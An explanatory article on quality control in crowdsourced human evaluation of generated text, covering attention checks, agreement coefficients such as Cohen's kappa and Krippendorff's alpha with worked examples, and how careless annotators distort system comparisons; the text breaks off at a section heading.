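# Quality control in crowdsourced evaluation of generated text: attention checks, agreement measures and how often papers report them

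## How crowd workers judge generated text and where errors enter

Natural language generation is the field of computer science that builds programs to write text, such as news summaries, stories, answers to questions and replies in a conversation. To test whether a new program writes better than an old one, researchers can use automatic metrics, which are cheap and commonly count the words that a generated text shares with a human-written one. However, *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) lists repeated findings that these scores do not follow readers' opinions. The alternative is to ask readers, who are called annotators in this role. Many researchers use crowd workers, who are recruited and paid through an online platform to do short tasks, while others ask students, experts or themselves.

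Language models now do much of this judging too, for example by choosing the better of two summaries. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found model judges in half of the papers they read closely. Human judgements still matter because researchers use them to test model judges. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure. Experts rank three research reports, which gives three pairwise results (the order A, B, C means that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C). The model's numerical scores for the same reports also give three results, and the judge's mark is the share of these results that match the experts'. If the experts rank carelessly, a good judge can get a low mark. Older automatic metrics also depend on human judgements. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out that researchers treat human annotations as the ground truth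 for testing metrics and also train metrics on them.

### One study from start to finish

A researcher comparing four summarisation systems might run each one on the same 100 news articles, which gives her 400 summaries. On a crowdsourcing platform, she asks three workers to score each summary for coherence from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), for a total of 1,200 judgements. A summary that gets a 4, a 4 and a 2 has an average of 3.33. Each system's system-level score is the average of its 300 judgements, and she publishes the ranking of the four systems by that score.

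In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 workers rate the coherence of summaries of 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories. Each article had five summaries, four written by systems and one reference summary from the collection. Three workers scored each summary on a seven-point scale, and each worker scored all five summaries of five articles. The best system, BART, averaged 5.25 and the weakest, Seneca, 3.52. The reference summaries averaged 4.33, lower than two of the systems. Their low score is less surprising given that many references in this collection are bullet points joined together, as Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues explain in *SummEval* (2020).

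The design is still in use. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used three annotators, who all read the same 100 pieces of writing and rated five qualities of each from 1 to 5. But "three per text" doesn't specify how many people took part in total. In the imagined study, the same three people might judge all 400 summaries, or 1,200 people might judge one each. Steen and Markert observe that readers can't tell which from most papers.

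All these studies are intrinsic evaluations, which measure properties of the text. An extrinsic evaluation would test whether the text serves its purpose, for instance whether people who read the summary can act on the news as well as people who read the article. Such studies take more time and money, and van der Lee and colleagues found only three among the papers they surveyed from two 2018 conferences.

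### Platforms and approval rates

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, was long the best-known crowdsourcing platform. Much of the research on crowd judgements used it, but it no longer exists, Amazon having set its permanent closure for September 30, 2026. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds. Of these, 53 had used the rival platform Prolific and 47 had used Mechanical Turk. The researchers' most common purpose was evaluating model output.

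On Mechanical Turk, the requester who posted a task approved or rejected each piece of work. Researchers filter workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that requesters approved. Fabbri and colleagues admitted workers from the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia who had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) required workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate.

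The filter on workers' past records measures their ability to judge text only indirectly. A worker can have a long record of tagging photographs without ever having judged a summary. A rejection did not always mean bad work, either. Krista Pawloski, who started on MTurk in 2008, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that requesters could deny that a worker had done the job and keep the money, without consequences.

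### Rating, ranking and choosing

With a rating scale, workers score each text on its own. This is quick, and the averages show how far apart two systems are, but people use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied aesthetic judgements rather than text, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some annotators gave a 1 or a 5 to a tenth of the items, and others did so for four fifths. If a generous worker scores more summaries from system A than from system B, A's average rises relative to B's even if its summaries are no better.

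Comparison avoids this problem, because a harsh reader and a mild one can still put two texts in the same order. In ranking, the worker orders all the texts for one article. In *One Reference or Many?* (2026), three annotators per paper ranked machine-written peer reviews from four systems. In best-worst scaling, the worker picks only the best and worst texts. In pairwise choice, the worker sees two texts and picks one. Four systems make six pairs, so the imagined study would need 1,800 choices instead of 1,200 ratings. A single ranking of four texts covers all six pairs, but the worker has to keep four summaries in mind. None of these methods shows whether the top text is actually good.

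For images, comparisons seem to give more consistent answers than ratings. Annotators in the aesthetic study came closer to the group's consensus order with pairwise choice than with ratings, and the eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) were both faster and more consistent when they compared. For summaries, the result depends on the quality being judged. Steen and Markert had workers rate and rank the same summaries and computed Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. Ranking produced higher agreement than rating for coherence (0.43 against 0.22) but lower agreement for repetition (0.18 against 0.27), probably because most of the summaries contained no repetition and workers, who could not declare a tie, had to order them anyway. Mei and colleagues found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of papers, pairwise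 choice and Likert scales (short rating scales) in 22% each, and ranking in 3%.

### The qualities judged

Coherence concerns the summary as a whole. In the definition Fabbri and colleagues gave their annotators, a summary should "build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". Fluency concerns the grammar and formatting of single sentences. A summary is faithful, or consistent, if the article supports everything in it. Relevance, which Zhang and colleagues call saliency, means that the summary picks out what matters in the article. Coverage is the amount of information in one text that also appears in another. Zhang and colleagues had workers score it from 1 to 5 in both directions between the summary and a reference summary.

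A summary can be good on one of these qualities and bad on another. For example, it may read beautifully but be false. Workers can judge fluency and coherence from the summary alone, but they have to read the article to judge faithfulness or relevance, so they are more tempted to skip that work.

Papers also name the qualities being judged inconsistently. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a study in which Howcroft and colleagues found 204 named qualities across 165 papers and could reduce them to 71. Evaluators in two studies that both report "fluency" may have answered different questions.

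### Four reasons to disagree

Take again the summary that got a 4, a 4 and a 2. Where does the 2 come from?

The worker may not have read the text. Some workers click through to collect the fee, but the ten researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) more often blamed honest mistakes, caused by tiredness or by shortcuts such as looking for keywords. A worker can now also pass the task to a language model. Of the 100 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 had noticed this in written answers, mostly from the style or speed of the answers. Researchers can't use style to detect it when workers only click a rating on a five-point scale.

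Workers can also read carefully but answer the wrong question. One summary in the collection of Fabbri and colleagues describes a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace, and says that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". Its facts are right, and experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, because they had lowered the consistency score for a fault in the prose. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports a similar problem with the same four qualities. Agreement on them was near zero, and the researchers kept only coherence and consistency. More detailed definitions help. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), people who received them gave more consistent judgements, and with the most detailed ones their answers matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases.

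Lack of skill is harder to detect. Another summary of the same story garbles it, saying the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". Experts scored an accurate summary 5.0 for consistency and the garbled one 2.0, while crowd workers scored them 3.8 and 3.4. The scores don't show whether the workers could not spot the errors or did not look for them.

Even able and careful workers will often contradict each other when two systems are close in quality. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) models this by giving each worker a capability *c* from 0 to 1 and each pair of texts a value *d* from −1 to 1, where 1 means that text A is plainly better, −1 that B is, and 0 that nobody could tell. The worker picks A with probability (*cd* + 1)/2. When *d* = 0.25, this probability is 0.6 for a worker with *c* = 0.8 and only 0.625 for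 a perfect worker (*c* = 1). The human annotators of *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs of set quality levels, such as excellent and good, and still preferred the better one in only 66.9% of cases.

Finally, the worker may simply think the summary disjointed, which is a legitimate opinion and not an error. Fabbri and colleagues had three experts score every summary, then review the cases where they were far apart while seeing one another's scores. The experts still differed most on coherence and relevance. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) notes low to moderate agreement on argument quality even among the experts who had devised the categories, who are unlikely to have misunderstood them. *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic comments, makes the clearest attempt to separate difference of opinion from error. Its annotators reviewed their own disagreements.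 They had at first given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and set aside differing answers that could both be true, they agreed on at least 72% for every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

Other researchers use different categories. Harvey and colleagues add cases in which the item lacks the information needed, such as when a worker has to judge faithfulness without the source article. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) follows Aroyo and Welty in distinguishing an unclear task, an unclear text and the annotator's own attitude. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites a scheme by Sandri and colleagues that is close to the one used here. Its categories are sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

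### What to remove, and when

Quality control should remove inattention, misunderstanding and lack of skill but preserve legitimate differences of opinion, at least where the aim is to learn how readers receive a text. Unlike a 2 from someone who did not read the summary, a 2 from a careful reader is evidence that some readers will dislike it. A researcher who deletes that rating to raise agreement ends up with an average that represents fewer people. Harvey and colleagues differ somewhat, recommending clearer instructions and categories for subjective disagreement as well, which makes sense if the researcher has one definite notion of coherence in mind.

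The right remedy depends on the source of the error. Excluding workers deals with inattention, and selecting or training them deals with lack of skill, but if the instructions are unclear, the next group of workers will have trouble with them too. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, which was unfair and could not have solved the problem.

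Researchers can intervene at three stages. Before the study, recruitment filters select workers by location, number of approved tasks and approval rate. Training explains each quality being judged with good and bad examples, and Zhang and colleagues also had workers restate the instructions in their own words. A qualification test gives workers trial items and admits only workers whose answers are close enough to an expert's.

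Attention checks are items with a known right answer that workers meet during the task, such as an instruction to ignore the task and select a particular option. Minimum completion times catch answers submitted faster than anyone could read. Velutharambath and colleagues, for example, excluded everyone who finished the questionnaire in under two minutes.

Afterwards, researchers exclude the judgements of workers who failed these tests and combine the rest, usually into an average or a majority vote. Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure how much more the annotators agreed than they would by chance. These statistics don't show whether a rating was careless or considered, and annotators who all misread the instructions in the same way will still agree very well.

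## What agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is percentage agreement, the share of items to which they give the same label. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Two people who pick at random between "faithful" and "unfaithful" match on half the summaries on average, and with three labels they match on a third, so percentage agreement tends to be higher on scales with fewer categories. It also tends to be higher when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

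### Cohen's kappa and a worked example

Chance-corrected coefficients subtract this accidental agreement. The best known is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

kappa = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Cohen's kappa is (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ), where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and kappa is the fraction of it that the annotators achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. *A*ₑ is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items the first annotator put in the category multiplied by the share the second annotator put in it.

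Suppose that two annotators label 100 summaries as faithful or unfaithful, in two different studies:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say faithful | 80 | 45 |
| Both say unfaithful | 5 | 40 |
| Only the first says faithful | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says faithful | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In case A, the first annotator calls 90 of the 100 summaries faithful and the second calls 85 faithful, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Their observed agreement of 0.85 exceeds chance by 0.07, out of a possible 0.22, which gives a kappa of 0.07/0.22 = 0.32. In case B, they call 55 and 50 summaries faithful, so chance agreement is 0.50. Observed agreement is again 0.85, but kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

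Artstein and Poesio show that when nearly all items fall into one category, kappa depends almost entirely on how well the annotators agree about the rare one. This is called the prevalence effect. In case A, the first annotator flagged 10 summaries as unfaithful and the second flagged 15, with only 5 in common. In case B, they flagged 45 and 50, with 40 in common.

The annotators in case A could have been just as careful as those in case B. Two annotators who each misjudge 8% of faithful summaries and 8% of unfaithful ones, with independent errors, will agree on about 85% of any collection. On average, their answers will look like case A if 95 of the 100 summaries are faithful, and like case B if 53 are. Their kappa is much lower in case A because more of the summaries are faithful, even though they work equally well in both cases.

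The low kappa is still informative. In case A, which has 95 faithful summaries, each annotator wrongly flags about 8 of them and correctly flags about 5 unfaithful ones, so most of the flags are false alarms. In the other collection, only about 4 of 47 flags are false alarms. A researcher who wants to know which summaries contain invented facts has poor data in case A, despite the 85% agreement. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa on similar grounds, since reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart.

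Kappas of 0.32 in one paper and 0.70 in another may differ only because the systems made mistakes at different rates. Researchers who reuse an old study's instructions on a newer, more faithful system will probably get a lower kappa. Readers can interpret the difference only if both papers report the table of answers, or at least the share of each answer.

Other formulas don't remove the difficulty. An older coefficient, S, assumes that all categories are equally likely. It is 0.70 in both cases, but adding categories that nobody uses raises it. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that is more stable when one category dominates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, notes that some recent studies with very lopsided data report AC1 alongside kappa. AC1 is 0.81 in case A and 0.70 in case B, which reverses the order, but neither AC1 nor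 S reveals the false alarms.

### More annotators

Cohen's kappa requires two annotators who both label every item, and crowd studies rarely look like that. Joseph Fleiss's coefficient of 1971 works with any fixed number of annotators per item, who need not be the same people each time. It defines agreement on one item as the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer. If two workers out of three call a summary faithful, one pair of the three agrees, and the item scores 0.33. In general, when *c* annotators judge an item and *n*ₖ of them choose category *k*, the item's agreement is

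Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / *c*(*c* − 1)

where the sum runs over the categories. The average over all items is *A*ₒ. For *A*ₑ, Fleiss pooled everyone's answers, squared each category's share of the pool and added up the squares. The rest is the same as for kappa.

Because of this pooling, Fleiss' kappa extends an older coefficient called Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name. If the first annotator were more lenient and said "faithful" in all 15 of case B's disagreements, Cohen's kappa would rise from 0.70 to 0.71 and Scott's pi would not change. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) rejects Cohen's kappa partly because systematic disagreement should not improve a measure of reliability. Artstein and Poesio also prefer pooled coefficients for predicting whether other annotators would give the same answers. They add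 that the difference is usually small, as it is here, and shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

### Graded answers and Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa and the ordinary Cohen's kappa count every disagreement in full. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. Cohen's weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but only for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha does the same for any number of annotators, and it allows for missing ratings:

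alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole collection, regardless of item. If ratings of the same summary differ as much as ratings of different summaries, alpha is 0. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers answer ten yes-or-no questions and agree on six, so *D*ₒ is 0.40. Since 14 of the 20 answers are the same, *D*ₑ is only 0.44, and alpha is 0.095.

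The researcher has to decide what "distance" means:

- Nominal distance is 0 if two ratings are the same and 1 if they differ, which suits unordered categories.
- Interval distance is the squared difference, which suits numbers whose steps are equal in size.
- Ordinal distance uses only the order of the ratings. It adds up all the ratings given at the two points and between them, subtracts half of those at the two end points, and squares the result. The step from 4 to 5 therefore counts for more when many ratings are 4s and 5s.

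The three pairs of ratings for the summary that got a 4, a 4 and a 2 have interval distances of 0, 4 and 4, which average 2.67. A summary with a 5, a 5 and a 1 would average 10.67. Both summaries average 0.67 on nominal distance.

The choice of distance function can change alpha substantially. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 with nominal distance, 0.82 with ordinal and 0.85 with interval. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated on a four-point scale how newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.76 with ordinal distance but 0.48 with nominal, because when observers disagreed, their ratings were mostly only one step apart.

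### Numerical ratings and the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is common in psychology and medicine but less so in research on language. It applies to numerical ratings and splits their variance into parts:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between annotators + remaining error)

A high intraclass correlation (ICC) means that ratings differ mainly because the texts differ. James sets out six versions. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which each item has its own random set of annotators, as often happens with crowd workers, and it can't separate differences in annotators' strictness from other error. ICC(2,1) is for studies in which the same annotators rate every item and represent a larger population, and it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. ICC(3,1) is for studies in which only those particular annotators matter, and it ignores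 constant differences in strictness.

If one annotator scores three summaries 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the two never agree exactly, but ICC(3,1) is 1. ICC(2,1) is 0.67, and alpha with interval distance is 0.55.

The other three versions, ICC(1,k), ICC(2,k) and ICC(3,k), describe the average of *k* ratings instead of a single one. They are higher because errors partly cancel out in an average. If ICC(1,1) is 0.30, the average of three ratings has an ICC of 0.56 and the average of ten has 0.81. System-level scores also average many ratings, so they can be stable even when alpha is low.

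The table below simplifies the one in James's guide. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha for two annotators and unordered categories is closer to Scott's pi than to Cohen's kappa, although the guide equates it with kappa.

| Coefficient | Suitable data | Annotators | Allows missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Unordered categories | Pairs | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories | Two | No |
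| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Any number, equal for every item | No |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | Two | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a matching distance | Two or more | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings | Two or more | Yes |

### Thresholds are conventions

Most researchers who interpret a coefficient use one of two scales. In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed calling values up to 0.2 slight, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Krippendorff was stricter in his 1980 textbook, advising researchers to discard data below 0.67, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, and regard 0.8 or more as good. Landis and Koch would therefore call the agreement fair in case A and substantial in case B, while Krippendorff would discard the data in case A and draw only tentative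 conclusions from case B.

Neither scale is based on a calculation of how much error a study can tolerate, and Artstein and Poesio call deciding what level of agreement is adequate "little more than a black art". Krippendorff wrote his limits for content analysis, and Artstein and Poesio describe how the limits spread to computational linguistics after a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta. Krippendorff had offered the 0.67 limit only tentatively, and he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A later textbook concluded that only 0.9 would satisfy everybody. In their own work, Artstein and Poesio found that annotations were of reasonable quality only when values were above 0.8, but they accept that others have built useful collections at 0.7.

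*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how the judgements will be used. A researcher who wants to remove every unfaithful summary from a collection relies on each label, whereas one who compares two systems relies on averages of hundreds. A fixed threshold also can't mean the same thing for two studies if the agreement value depends on how common each answer is and on which distance the researcher picked. James mentions a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal limits with benchmarks from repeated studies, which at least compares a study with similar ones.

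### Whether low agreement is a fault

Researchers would have to throw away most human evaluations of generated text if they applied Krippendorff's limits. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, collected the agreement figures from ten years of papers at specialist conferences on text generation. The averages were 0.40 for Cohen's kappa, 0.53 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.62 for alpha. They think the standard is at fault, not the data. Readers differ in education, background knowledge and ideas about good language, and no guidelines will change that. They had already warned, in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), that researchers who concentrate on reducing disagreement may end up favouring output that is less like natural human language. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* points out that more than one answer is often correct. Harvey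 and colleagues note that agreement may not mean much when annotators simply state a preference.

In a pilot study, seven judges rated ten questions from SQuAD, a public collection of text passages with questions about them. The researchers revised their guidelines repeatedly, but some disagreement always remained. On fluency, the three native speakers of English had a Fleiss' kappa below 0.4, but one of them was stricter and never scored a question higher than the other two did. In Flickr-8k, a much larger collection, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Their kappa was 0.52, while the correlation between their ratings, measured with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, was 0.98. When the experts differed, the second tended to score higher than the first and the third higher than the second. Amidei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a correlation next to the agreement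 coefficient. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, includes this pairing among the field's proposed remedies for weak human evaluation.

Correlation is a useful addition, but differences in how strictly annotators score leave the ranking of systems unchanged only if every annotator rates every system. Otherwise, the researcher needs annotators to agree on the actual scores.

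The contrast between 0.52 and 0.98 is also less dramatic than it looks. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the four ratings, so ratings one step apart count as a complete disagreement, and an ordinal alpha would probably have been higher. Gamma, by contrast, overstates agreement. It compares the number of item pairs that two annotators put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, and leaves out every pair that either of them tied. In case A, 80 × 5 = 400 pairs are in the same order and 10 × 5 = 50 are in opposite orders, so gamma is (400 − 50)/(400 + 50) = 0.78. On the scale that Amidei and colleagues use, that is a "very large" correlation, even though most of the warnings may be false.

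The main objection to their argument is that bad instructions also produce low agreement. *RankME* (2018) observes that researchers tend to attribute inconsistent ratings to individual preferences. It reports that combining a continuous scale with comparison between texts made ratings significantly more consistent. Individual preferences therefore can't explain all of the earlier inconsistency. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of twenty years of human evaluations, which found that many researchers had not defined the quality being rated or had given annotators no examples.

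Amidei and colleagues' data include a likely case of misunderstanding. In a contest between question-writing systems, the first of six judges correlated strongly with the second and third on question variety but weakly with the fourth and sixth. The researchers advise caution with the fourth and sixth judges' variety scores. On another criterion, the first and third judges had a perfect negative correlation, which could mean that one of them read the scale in reverse.

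A researcher can't tell from a coefficient alone which explanation of low agreement is right. She can rewrite the instructions and see whether agreement improves, or give the same annotators the same texts some weeks later. An annotator who again gives the disjointed summary a 2 has a stable view of it, but that view may rest on a misreading, so she can ask him for his reasons. If he now gives it a 4, his first rating is weak evidence about the summary. Low agreement is a good reason to make these checks before deciding whether to discard the data.

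### Agreement does not establish correctness

Measurement theory distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random errors make a measurement unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid, meaning it does not capture what the researcher wanted to measure. Agreement coefficients detect random errors, because these make annotators contradict each other, but they do not detect an error that every annotator makes. If every crowd worker had lowered the consistency score of the "camera camera camera" summary to the same degree, the scores would have agreed perfectly but measured fluency instead of consistency.

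Agreement can rise for bad reasons. James mentions guidelines that oversimplify the question and tight deadlines that push annotators towards superficial judgements. Two workers who assume that any summary containing a number from the article must be faithful will agree more often than two who read the article and weigh each claim. Many teams then treat the majority answer as the truth, as Harvey and colleagues describe, so the shared mistake becomes part of the standard. Selecting workers carefully does not guarantee correct answers either. The screening trial by Zhang and colleagues found workers who agreed well, but it did not show that they were right.

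To show that annotators' answers are correct, researchers need evidence from outside the group, such as experts' answers or errors they planted in the texts. Agreement is still worth measuring first, because when a question has one right answer, two annotators who contradict each other cannot both be right.

### How little a 20-item pilot shows

Researchers often measure agreement on a small sample and then assign one annotator per item. For *CCSBENCH*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025) had two Mechanical Turk workers answer yes-or-no questions about 20 summaries of each of two types. Agreement ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across the questions. They do not name a coefficient, but every value is a multiple of one twentieth, so the figures are apparently the share of summaries on which the two workers agreed. The researchers considered this sufficient and assigned one worker to each of the 240 summaries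 in the main evaluation.

Agreement on 17 of 20 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%, and even agreement on all 20 is compatible with a true rate of 84%. An agreement of 0.85 may also be no better than chance if the pilot had a similar proportion of favourable answers to the main evaluation, where between 91% and 98% were favourable. Two workers who said "yes" 93% of the time without reading would agree on 87% of items.

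Kappa is more fragile still. Shrink case A to 20 summaries, so that both annotators call 16 faithful and 1 unfaithful, and they disagree about 3. Kappa is 0.32, as before. If one annotator changes one answer, so that they agree on a second unfaithful summary, it jumps to 0.61. If one of them instead changes his mind about the only summary they had both flagged, it drops to −0.08. For larger samples there is an approximate standard error:

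√(*A*ₒ(1 − *A*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

where *n* is the number of items. With 100 summaries, the 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.84 in case B and 0.00 to 0.64 in case A. The second interval is wider because chance leaves less room for agreement, and this magnifies every accident of sampling.

Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the uncertainty in alpha by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating the coefficient for each one. In their newspaper example, five observers made 159 judgements of 40 articles, which gave 239 pairs of judgements. Each of the 10,000 samples consisted of 239 pairs drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results lay between 0.71 and 0.81. There was a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because pairs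 from the same article share judgements and so are not independent. Drawing whole articles instead of pairs would avoid this.

A significance test against chance can show only that agreement is above zero, which Cohen considered trivial, so it cannot replace a confidence interval.

### What a usable report of agreement contains

Among the 24 papers with agreement figures that Amidei and colleagues examined, nine used a coefficient that did not suit the data, for example Fleiss' kappa for numerical ratings. Three mentioned a "kappa" without specifying which. Almost none gave the number of items behind the figure, and few said whether the annotators had worked independently. A reader needs the following:

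- The full name of the coefficient, including the version of the ICC.
- The type of scale, and for alpha or weighted kappa the distance or weights.
- The number of items and how the researchers chose them, since a sample of easy texts will flatter the result.
- The number of annotators per item and in total.
- A confidence interval and the method behind it.
- Whether the figure dates from before or after the researchers excluded anyone. Removing workers who disagree with the rest raises agreement automatically.
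- Whether the annotators had discussed the items or seen each other's answers. Artstein and Poesio regard data from after a discussion as unusable for estimating whether new annotators would agree. Fabbri and colleagues' experts, who reviewed their scores in a second round, have a separate coefficient for each round.
- A table of the answers, like the one for cases A and B, so that readers can see which categories caused the disagreement.

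Most of this fits into two sentences, as in this invented example: "Sixty workers rated 400 summaries, with three workers independently rating each summary. Before any exclusions, Krippendorff's alpha for coherence (1–5, ordinal distance) was 0.41, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.49 from resampling whole summaries."

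## How careless answers and small pools of annotators distort comparisons

Researchers who compare systems care more about the ranking than about the score of any one summary. Averages over hundreds of judgements can rank systems correctly even when many individual judgements are poor. But careless answers make the differences between systems look smaller, and when only a few people judge, their personal tastes don't average out.

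### Random answers shrink the gap between systems

Suppose careful readers would give system A an average coherence score of 4.0 and system B 3.6, a gap of 0.40. Some workers click without reading. They don't know what they are rating, so their scores have the same average, *r*, for both systems. If they supply a share *p* of the judgements, the expected scores are:

- System A: (1 − *p*) × 4.0 + *p* × *r*
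- System B: (1 − *p*) × 3.6 + *p* × *r*

Subtracting one from the other removes *r* and leaves a gap of (1 − *p*) × 0.40. With *p* = 0.3, the expected gap is 0.28.

Detecting a smaller gap takes more judgements. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error in an average, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgements. To detect a gap 0.7 times as large with the same confidence, the researcher needs a standard error 0.7 times as large, and therefore 1/0.7² ≈ 2.04 times as many judgements, or about 610 per system instead of 300.

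This calculation holds if the ratings vary as much as before, but random clicking usually makes them vary more. If careful ratings have a variance of 1 and careless ones are spread evenly from 1 to 5, she needs about three times as many judgements. If the careless workers always click 4, the gap shrinks just as much but the ratings vary less, so one and a half times as many are enough.

Dilution also makes separate studies hard to compare. The same two systems have an expected gap of 0.36 with 10% random answers and 0.20 with 50%, so someone who reads both papers might conclude that B has closed much of the gap. If the share of random answers, *p*, is known, dividing the observed gap by (1 − *p*) recovers the original 0.40, but it also increases the standard error by the same factor, so the study is no more sensitive.

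The ranking is reliable only if carelessness affects both systems equally. Suppose careful workers would give systems A and B an average of 4.0 each, and random answers average 3.0. If 10% of A's judgements and 50% of B's are random, A scores 3.9 and B scores 3.5. This could happen if the researcher evaluates B months later with different workers, or copies its score from an older paper. It is much less likely if every worker scores both systems in the same session.

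Real careless workers often do not answer at random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets that still contained answers from people the original researchers had identified as spammers. The spammers were 19 of the 123 raters in DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and 40 of the 207 Mechanical Turk workers who answered a survey. Most of them had answer patterns similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer.

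The formula also applies to workers who always give the same answer, since that answer does not depend on the system either. It does not account for workers who use a shortcut, such as rewarding length. If half of the judgements come from such workers and they favour B by 0.50, the expected gap is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.05, so B is expected to score higher even though it is the worse system.

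### Medians and majority votes

If several workers give the same summary numerical ratings, the researcher can limit the influence of any one worker by taking the median. When two careful workers give a summary a 4 and a careless one gives it a 1, the mean is 3 but the median is 4. As long as fewer than half of the ratings are careless, the median lies within the range of the careful ones. But the median also limits the influence of careful workers who disagree with the majority. A summary rated 4, 4 and 2 has the same median as one rated 4, 4 and 5, even if the worker who gave the 2 considered it carefully.

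Researchers usually combine workers' labels, such as "faithful" and "unfaithful", by majority vote. If three independent workers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five workers, the figure rises to 94.2%. Voting lowers accuracy when workers are usually wrong, for instance on a question that most of them misread. If three workers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

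The gain depends on workers making errors independently. Suppose that 15% of the summaries contain a mistake that no worker notices, and that on the rest each worker is right 94% of the time. Each worker is still about 80% accurate overall, but the majority of three is now right in only 84% of cases, and adding more workers cannot raise this above 85%.

Careless workers can also make the same errors. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes the common trick of always choosing the same option, often the first. If two of three workers always choose the first option, that option wins every majority vote.

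### Estimating each worker's error rates

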